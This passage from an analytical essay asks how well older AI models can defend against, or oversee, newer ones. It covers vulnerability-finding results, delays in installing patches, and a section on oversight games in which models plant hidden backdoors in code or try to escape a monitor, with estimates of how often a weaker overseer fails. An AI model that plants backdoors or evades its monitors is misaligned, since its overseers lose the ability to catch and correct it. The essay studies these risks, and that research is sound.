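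The rediscovery rate also depends on whose flaws it counts. A defender using last year's model might have fixed 100 flaws, including 8 of the 10 that an attacker would have found. The attacker then rediscovers only 8% of the defender's flaws, but the program's safety depends on the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender has fixed, which is 80%.

### How often people found the same flaws

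The best-known measurements predate language models, and they disagree. In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group's records for 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock in a typical year, under 1% in a 90-day period, and 40% over the full 14 years.

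*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports higher rediscovery rates, based on more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in four widely used programs. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it, in practice before a fix was public. The overall rate was 12.7%. Rates ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system, except in OpenSSL, a cryptography library, where only 2 of 57 flaws had a second finder.

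Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The private group in the RAND report was highly skilled and wanted flaws it could use in attacks, while the public was often looking for other kinds of flaw by other methods. Herr and colleagues counted every case in which two parties reported the same flaw, even if both had used the same tool. Easy flaws also have more finders. Bugcrowd, a company that helps software makers pay outsiders for reports, told Herr and colleagues that its rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next tier.

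A blog post by hboeck objects that RAND could not know how many of the flaws other people had found, because it could not see which ones other attackers were keeping secret. This is a fair criticism of the 5.7% figure as a measure of all discovery, but it matters less for defence, because attackers who keep a flaw secret don't get it fixed.

RAND's figures are also hard to reconcile. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. At a constant rate, about 13% of the flaws would become public in the first year, which is more than twice the 5.7% rediscovery rate and within the range that Herr and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from flaws that the group published itself, which don't count as rediscovery.

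Of the two studies, RAND's is closer to the case of a weaker defender, because it measures how much of an expert's stock of flaws everyone else finds. Most of the stock survived for years, so the defenders did badly by that measure. But nobody was then using automated readers to search whole programs continuously, so the percentages don't apply to AI models. Fixing flaws was still worthwhile. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws in Firefox and Chromium are to find, and concluded that patching makes attackers' searches harder.

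### The cost of one more flaw

A defender with an old model could try to compensate by searching more. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used nearly 300 open-source programs to work out how many more machines this would take with fuzzing. Doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in half the time. Finding additional flaws in the same time takes far more machines, because each additional flaw might require doubling the number again. Ten more flaws would then take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many machines.

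This is because flaws differ in how often a generated input triggers them. Suppose one input in a million triggers the first flaw, one in two million the next, and one in four million the one after that. Each flaw takes twice as much searching to find as the one before. Böhme and Falk estimated the results for huge fleets of machines by rescaling the timings of ordinary runs. They assumed that the machines would share their progress instantly, so a real fleet would need more computing.

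This is good news for a defender whose opponent only searches more. In one example, Google no longer finds flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month and fixes the five critical flaws it finds. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 100 times as many machines as Google used that month, or 250 million, would find at most five more.

But the result assumes that both sides use the same fuzzer. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems with language models found most of the flaws that laboratory fuzzing had missed, because the models could work out the right input from the code. An attacker that reasons better therefore doesn't need the exponential increase in effort. A defender that keeps rerunning its old model probably faces diminishing returns, at least for flaws that the model rarely detects.

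The defender can also change how the old model searches. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports on a conference talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University. His team's benchmark was the 479 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reportedly found in the Linux kernel. Using earlier GPT models, the team found about 300 flaws. It found about 600 after giving the models a better workflow, and about 1,000 after also training them on the properties of known flaws.

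This is the strongest evidence that better methods can make up for an older model, but it is second-hand and compares only totals. The team's 1,000 flaws might include most of the 479 or very few of them, and a defender needs to know which. The team also found flaws faster than it could write them up, so how many the kernel's developers have confirmed is unclear.

### Successive models on Firefox

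The most detailed comparison of successive models on one program comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to its announcement, which Schneier quotes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. An early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that 14 of the 22 earlier flaws were high-severity.

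Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, and about 13 times as many high-severity ones. Some people had suspected that most of the 271 were trivial. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred this from Mozilla's official advisory, which credited Claude with only three flaws. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that those three were separate, earlier reports from Anthropic, and that the advisory groups flaws found inside Mozilla under shared entries.

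Several of the flaws had gone undetected through years of other searches. Of those Mozilla has described, one was 15 years old and another was 20. A third was in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively.

The search system improved along with the model. Opus 4.6 found the 22 flaws during Mozilla's early collaboration with Anthropic. Mozilla then built its own system, which has a model look for a flaw in a particular file and write a test that triggers it. The system runs many such searches in parallel, removes duplicates and passes the results to engineers. Mozilla developed the system with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. It credits both the better model and the better system, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

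Mozilla's breakdown of its April fixes is a somewhat fairer comparison, because several models were running in the same system by then. The approximate figures are based on Mozilla saying that 111 of the flaws split roughly into thirds.

| How Mozilla learned of the flaw | Flaws fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
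| Other models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

These figures give a rough estimate of the share of flaws Mythos Preview could have found that other models had already found. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, but 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. The estimate assumes that other models found all the flaws behind that increase, about 80, plus the 37 in April, and that Mythos Preview would have found every one of them if they had still been there. The other models would then have found about 117 of 425 flaws, or 28%. Even on these assumptions, which favor the other models, only Mythos Preview would have found the remaining 300 or so.

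That estimate reflects what the other models found, which may be much less than they could have found. Mozilla has not said how many files each model searched or how much it spent on each. If Opus 4.6 had searched the same files for as long, the gap might have been much smaller.

An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to succeed against Firefox, because the browser runs each website's code in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits the damage the code can do. Mozilla had also changed the browser's design some years earlier to block one method of escaping the sandbox. In Mozilla's logs, the models tried that method many times and failed. This kind of defence works without anyone finding the individual flaws, so it doesn't depend on the rediscovery rate. A weaker defender that can't match an attacker's search may do better by limiting what an attacker can do with any one flaw.

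### From a flaw to a working attack

Newer models' lead over older ones is clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

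Anthropic's figures for Firefox show a much larger jump in working exploits, from two with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview. That is a ratio of about 90 to 1, compared with about 12 to 1 for flaws found.

The difference is smaller when a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. On one such benchmark, from the security firm Irregular, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview took over one of the institute's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model the institute had tested failed all 10. These results only go up to June 2026, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2.

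Some tests showed hardly any gap. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cites an evaluation by the institute that found the two models comparable. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The finished version did clearly better on harder tests. Tests that are too easy could also mislead a company that is checking whether its old overseer has kept up, because they make the old and new models look equal.

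Defenders can fix flaws without building exploits, and Mozilla generally doesn't try to build them. It treats certain kinds of crash as serious and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any of them. A company that fixes everything its model finds is therefore less exposed to this gap. But a company with more flaws than it can fix has to prioritize, and a weaker model may rank them badly. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both had early access to Mythos Preview, reported that it combined minor flaws into a serious attack. An older model might have ranked those flaws lowest.

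Being able to build exploits also helps a model avoid false positives, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview may have improved most as a searcher in avoiding false positives and judging severity. When Mozilla tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 some years ago, they produced too many false positives to be practical. Mozilla credits the improvement since then to software that lets a model write and run its own tests. An older model with that software could avoid many of the same mistakes.

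### Code that older tools had already searched

Epoch AI is much less certain that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. In April 2026, when 21 large organisations got access to Mythos Preview, serious vulnerabilities recorded at those organisations were 142% above their 2025 average. In May they were 262% above it. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

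The best evidence for this view comes from curl, which has had unusually thorough security checks. Its developers had already used several AI tools on it, including one from the security company AISLE that has found five vulnerabilities in curl and also reviews proposed changes to it. Mythos Preview then searched the code. Of the five vulnerabilities it reported, four were false positives and one was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

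The older tools seem to have found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find. But curl is much smaller than a browser, and few programs get as much attention. The result suggests that defenders with weaker tools can protect a small program if they search it thoroughly first. The newer model found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which experts had also examined for years but AI had searched much less.

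A stronger model can also miss vulnerabilities that other systems find. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company's system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, an operating system, after Anthropic had finished searching it with Mythos Preview. FreeBSD's developers confirmed all three. This means a company shouldn't stop searching with its old model just because a new one is better overall. But it doesn't show that a weaker defender would have stopped Mythos Preview, because the defender also has to find what the attacker found.

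### Small models that were shown the right code

AISLE also tested whether small models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models only the faulty function from FreeBSD's file-sharing code, with some explanation of how the program uses it. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model that costs $0.11 per million *tokens* (word fragments). The models differed more on a subtler flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. One explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third declared the code robust.

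After a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times on each version:

| Model | Reported a flaw in the faulty code | Reported a flaw in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
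| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models caught the flaw every time but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Three of them gave the same verdict whether the flaw was there or not, so their success on the faulty version is weak evidence that they understood it. If the payment company's overseer performed at these rates and one change in 100 was dangerous, it would flag the dangerous change along with about 66 harmless ones. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on this test, though it failed another of Fort's tests by calling a harmless piece of code dangerous. Many larger models failed that test too.

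Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells a system of this kind. But he says the tests do not show small models finding such flaws on their own. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that people cited the results as if they showed this.

Semgrep, which sells a competing kind of code scanner, tested the harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight runs each on the same two flaws. When the models had to search the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. When they got only the faulty function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time. The OpenBSD flaw depends on three conditions. Even with only the faulty function to examine, the models identified all three in just 4 of 40 runs, and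 in one of those 4 the model concluded that the code was safe.

Even the whole-file test was easier than a real search, because Semgrep had already picked the right file. On the other hand, Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show how often that model would have succeeded in eight attempts. Vidoc Security also tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings, using GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent. In *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, The Decoder treats this attempt as further evidence that Mythos Preview's abilities are not exclusive to it.

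The two tests' results are compatible. Older and smaller models can often recognise a flaw when someone points them to the right few lines, but they don't reliably find those lines in a long file. Reviewing short changes makes the search easier, as it did in the AI Cyber Challenge, so an overseer's main problem in such reviews may be false positives.

Like the contest systems, the models Semgrep tested missed different things from one another. In the whole-file test, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight runs, and Opus 4.6 never did. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven runs, and Qwen did in one.

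### Giving defenders the new model first

Defenders can avoid relying on an older model if they get the newest one before attackers do. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies access to the model to secure important software. Anthropic offered participants as much as $100 million of free use of the model, and gave another $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Epoch AI counts OpenAI's Daybreak programme as part of the same surge in spending.

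Participants reported large benefits. Palo Alto Networks said it got as much done in under three weeks with the newest models, including OpenAI's, as in a year of *penetration testing*, in which people try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Amazon's cloud business found more to improve in some of its best-tested code. These are the companies' own accounts, and they don't show how well an older model would have done with the same budget.

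The head start can be short. By 13 May, when Schneier wrote about GPT-5.5, a publicly available model was close to the early version of Mythos Preview, though still well behind the finished version at building exploits. A programme of this kind works by removing the capability gap, so its success is not evidence that a weaker defender can cope with such a gap.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". If he is right, a program cleaned by a strong enough model would stay safe from later models, and the age of the model defending it would matter much less. The curl result fits this view. But Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, and programmers keep adding code that may contain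 new ones. Mozilla therefore plans to have its system check each change as it enters the code, as last year's model does for the payment company.

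## How long a fix takes to protect anyone

A flaw that a defender has found stays open to attack until the people who run the software install a fix. Getting to that point usually takes six steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the software's maintainers.
2. The maintainers confirm that it is real and decide how serious it is.
3. Somebody writes a patch.
4. Other people review and test the patch.
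5. The maintainers release a new version.
6. Everyone who runs the software installs it.

Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge took 45 minutes on average to patch a flaw, but nobody had to release or install the patches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes Jen Roberts of ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-funded the contest, as saying that patching software in healthcare takes 491 days on average, about 16,000 times as long.

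The contest measured the time until a system submitted its patch, whereas the 491 days presumably run until hospitals have installed one. Writing patches faster makes little difference when the other steps are this slow. If a supplier spends 3 of the 491 days writing the patch, cutting those 3 days to 45 minutes still leaves hospitals waiting 488 days.

### Why PHP's fix took so long

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, either of which could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of each step.

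A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while repairing something else. The security team thought an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody found a way. The team came up with several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons written by other people. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay a "structural failure". A model that writes patches in 45 minutes would not have helped much, because the team already had several fixes to choose from.

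AI did help confirm the danger. The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, Calif reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Fixing it became the top priority, and people eventually worked on it around the clock, but the release still took another 71 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the August report |
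|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the danger | 0 |
| 17 October | Earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws | 67 |
| 20 October | Details leak online | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes | 71 |

In 2024 the team knew of a flaw but couldn't tell how dangerous it was, as can happen to an older model. A stronger searcher determined the danger two years later.

AI has also given the maintainers more to do. Between July and mid-October the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to help check reports and group those with the same cause, but "a person makes every call" and works on every patch.

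### Installing the fix

On the day of the release, server administrators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The University of Vienna and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre were among those that did so, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). Organisations still using PHP 8.1 or older got no official fix and had to move to a newer version.

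Many organisations can't easily take their systems offline to install a patch. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, installing a patch took a machine offline for one round, and US defence officials face the same trade-off with systems that support military operations. "We can't afford the downtime," Roger Greenwell of the Defense Information Systems Agency says in Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’*. Greenwell adds that suppliers are searching their own code in depth and releasing patches faster than ever. Faster discovery has therefore left more patches waiting to be installed.

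It has also left less time to check patches. Colin Hankey of the State Department says staff can no longer work out exactly what a patch will do before they install it, so they accept more risk than they used to. Some patches fail. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported a zero-day to a supplier, which issued a patch several weeks later. A second scan showed the patch did not work, and the supplier had to try again.

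### How quickly attackers moved in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives the main figures:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
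| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) |

Exploited vulnerabilities rose by about two-thirds per month. Google's researchers attribute this mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. Anyone who studies a released patch can see where the flaw was, so each release starts a race between attackers and people who haven't installed it. One of the researchers thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search for unknown flaws. This is only a possible explanation, and attackers also had many more public flaws to choose from.

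Most disclosed flaws are never used in a known attack. If every month brought at least as many disclosures as January, attackers exploited fewer than 4 in every 1,000. A defender who knew which flaws attackers would choose could skip nearly all the downtime, but that is hard to predict, as it was in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy computers to observe attackers, recorded one of these races almost minute by minute. PaperCut, which makes software for managing office printers, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. Four days later, when a fixed version was already available, an attacker started work from an empty workspace. The first break-in at a real organisation came just under four hours after that.

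The main campaign began the next morning. The attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, about 49 hours after starting, the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education.

The attacker directed hundreds of AI agents that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for releasing its models openly. A year earlier, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that language models were much worse at writing exploits than at writing patches. By August 2026, defenders could no longer count on models being bad at writing exploits. The attacker gained full administrative control of only 12 organisations' networks, but did not follow up on every break-in straight away, so this doesn't show that the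 others resisted.

### Attacks before the fix

Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that the company's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix was released. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

Attempted attacks increased rapidly after the leak on 20 October. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) gives counts from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total reached millions the same day.

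Despite these attempts, nobody had confirmed a successful attack by the next day, and the company behind Wordfence, a security tool for websites, had seen none across the more than 5 million sites it protects. The first serious cases emerged within a week. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers linked to China hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. But the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that the damage was still very small relative to the number of attempts.

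Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software maintainer who found that secrecy may no longer work. The maintainer's AI agents could find a flaw before the public patch was available, given only a rough idea of what it was about. If attackers can do the same, a 71-day repair involving several organisations gives them many chances to pick up a hint.

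A reader's comment on Schneier's post cites a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days from M-Trends, a security report. That would mean exploitation began, on average, a week before the fix. This could be consistent with Google's finding about known flaws, because a few zero-days that attackers used for months before a fix could pull the average below zero even if attackers exploited most flaws after the fix.

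### Losing to an attacker that is no stronger

Defenders had already found the PaperCut flaws and released a fix, but the attacker still broke into 395 organisations that had not installed it in time. The attacker did not need a better model than the defenders had. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models have closed the gap with the leading ones. Even if they are still behind, an attacker who can read the advisory and the patch has much less left to discover.

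Suppose a defender and an attacker find the same flaw on the same day. If the defender needs D days to get a fix installed and the attacker needs A days to build a working attack, the software is exposed for D − A days. Calif and OpenAI both reported the PHP flaw on 11 August, so two teams did find it at almost the same time. An attacker who also found it that day and spent a month building an attack would still have had about six weeks to use it before the fix came out, and longer against anyone slow to install the fix.

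A delay in delivering fixes has much the same effect as using an older model. If fixes take two months to reach users, the software they run today is protected only against flaws the defender's model had found by two months ago. For a defender using a year-old model, the effective lag is 14 months. As a rough illustration, at the current growth rate of METR's time horizons, the extra two months widen the gap with the newest models from about 10 times to about 15 times.

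The same reasoning applies to giving defenders a new model first. Project Glasswing's head start may have been as short as 36 days, about half the time PHP needed just to release its fix. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but the full danger became clear only with the August reports.

### Ways to shorten the delay

Amazon argues that organisations should measure patching times in hours, because attackers no longer wait the 7 or 30 days that the usual deadlines allow. Greenwell wants products that can patch themselves "at a moment's notice" without going offline. Neither offers evidence that large organisations can already work this way.

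A company could save time by letting a model approve and install fixes without human review, but many patches that pass every automated test are still wrong. PHP's team hesitated for months partly because it feared choosing a bad fix for software that so many websites depend on.

Another answer is to stop flaws before release. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI's search abilities into their work, but warns of a risky period before then. The payment company's overseer already checks changes before release, so a dangerous change it catches never goes into use and nobody has to install a fix. Fixes for older flaws still have to go through all six steps. The PHP flaws, for example, affected versions from the previous decade, long before a capable model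 could have reviewed them.

How quickly a fix protects customers also depends on how the supplier delivers its software. The PaperCut attacker targeted products that customers run on their own servers, so each customer had to install the fix separately. When the supplier runs the software itself, one installation can protect every customer.

Filters that block suspicious traffic can help people who have not yet installed a fix, and both cases offer some evidence of this. Cloudflare's filter defeated the PaperCut attacker at least once. Wordfence blocked more than 74,000 attempts to probe or exploit the PHP flaws by the day after the release, according to Riley. Some of those sites may already have had the fix, and some of the attempts might have failed anyway, so the count doesn't show how many break-ins the filter prevented. A filter also has to recognise an attack, which is much harder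 before any defender knows about the flaw.

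## How well weaker models judge stronger ones

A security team can check whether a flaw is real by running a file that triggers it, but an overseer often has no such test. If the payment company asks its newest model which supplier to use and the answer is subtly slanted, last year's model has to judge the argument. One way to measure how well a weaker model does this is to set it against a stronger one in a game with a clear winner.

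### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues based their analysis of chains of overseers on four such games. In each, the overseer tries to prevent something and the overseen model tries to get away with it. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025 and tried almost every pairing of 14 models, from a small Llama model to the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT.

They measured skill with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is G and the overseen model's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

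p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the overseer is 400 points behind the model it oversees, the exponent is 1, and the overseer wins 1/(1 + 10) of the games, or about 9%. If it is 200 points behind, it wins 24%.

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as the overseen model, because it may be better at catching deception than at deceiving. Engels and colleagues compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

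They assumed that skill at a game depends on general ability, g, in three stages. Below some minimum, g₁, a model can't really play, and small gains in ability make no difference. Above some maximum, g₂, it plays as well as the game allows. In between, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

E₁ is the rating of a model that can't play, and α is the number of game points that each point of general ability is worth. To test this, models wrote programs for a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings followed the expected pattern. More general ability didn't help once a model had found the perfect strategy.

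The four oversight games were more complicated:

- In Mafia, a party game, one player secretly works against five others, who vote on whom to expel. The overseer plays the five.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer decides which is right without seeing the text that the question is about.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseen model adds a hidden fault to a working program, and the overseer judges whether the program contains one.
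- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the AI got out.

The table shows how each side's skill changed with general ability. The last column gives the estimated chance that the overseer succeeds when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Skill of abler overseen models | Skill of abler overseers | Success at a 400-point gap |
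|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Higher | Higher, with a steeper rise | 13.5% |
| Debate | About the same | Higher | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Much higher | Slightly higher | 10.0% |
| Wargames | About the same | Higher | 9.4% |

A judge picking a side at random would be right half the time in Debate, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. In the other three games, the overseer would fail about nine times in ten. The worked example gave a similar result, 9%, for a 400-point gap in game ratings. The gap here is 400 points of general ability, which can mean a larger or smaller gap in ratings for a particular game.

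The estimates also allow for chains, in which intermediate models each oversee the next one up. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds. More steps mean smaller gaps, but every step has to succeed. Suppose each point of general ability is worth one game point to both sides:

| Steps across a 400-point gap | Game that favours neither side | Game that favours the overseer by 400 points |
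|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |

A chain therefore helps only if an overseer would usually beat an equally able opponent. If the overseer has a strong advantage in the game, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points of general ability.

### What the games leave out

The 14 models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap in any game was 274 points. The figures for a 400-point gap assume that the trends continue beyond that and that neither side's skill levels off. The estimate for Backdoor Code depends heavily on these assumptions. It has the overseer losing nine times in ten, but in the games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest overseers.

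Backdoor Code also didn't account for false positives. The overseer won if it flagged the altered program or if the hidden fault didn't work, so an overseer that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

Researchers told the overseen models to misbehave. A model with dangerous aims of its own might try harder or choose a better time to act. The hidden faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. In Wargames, the models only described what they would do, which is much easier than doing it. Debate assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge.

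Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes the steps are independent, but a mistake at one step could make a mistake at the next more or less likely. The percentages are therefore too uncertain to use as forecasts for a real company. The differences between the games are more informative because they show that the same gap in general ability can matter a great deal in one kind of oversight and very little in another.

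### Teaching a stronger model

OpenAI studied a related problem in 2023, the year it formed its Superalignment team. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model could train a stronger one without passing on its own mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure, which later researchers have also used:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the teacher.
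2. Have the teacher answer new questions, and train a large model on its answers, including the wrong ones. This is the student.
3. Train the large model separately on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score from the third step. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

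A student can outperform its teacher because it may already be able to do the task from its earlier training, so the teacher's answers only have to show it which task to do. But the student may also learn to imitate the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions. This improved results on most of their language tasks.

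The method works less well when the teacher is far behind the student. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested this on image recognition, with teachers of varying quality and a student whose ceiling was 74%. The PGR was high when the teacher was close to that ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. Even at the same PGR, a wider gap leaves the student further below its ceiling. At a PGR of 0.6, the student falls 8 points short when the gap is 20 points and 16 points short when the gap is 40.

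*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical account of the limits of training a stronger "student" model on a weaker "teacher" model's answers. The student's errors depend partly on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. They also depend on when training stops, because a student that trains too long starts to copy the teacher's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that disagrees with its teacher is not necessarily wrong.

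All of this research studies training, not the oversight of a finished model. In training, the student's knowledge can make up for the teacher's mistakes. But when an older model overseeing a newer one wrongly approves a dangerous change, the newer model's knowledge does not correct the verdict. The students in these experiments were also not trying to mislead anyone. The experiments show that a weak model's judgements can be useful in training a stronger one, but not that a weak model can catch a stronger one misbehaving.

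### What the overseer can see

An overseer's success also depends on how much evidence it has. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four sources of this evidence: the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other models.

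Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from AISI and several leading AI companies, called it a unique opportunity for safety but warned that this opportunity might not last. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors that could read this reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

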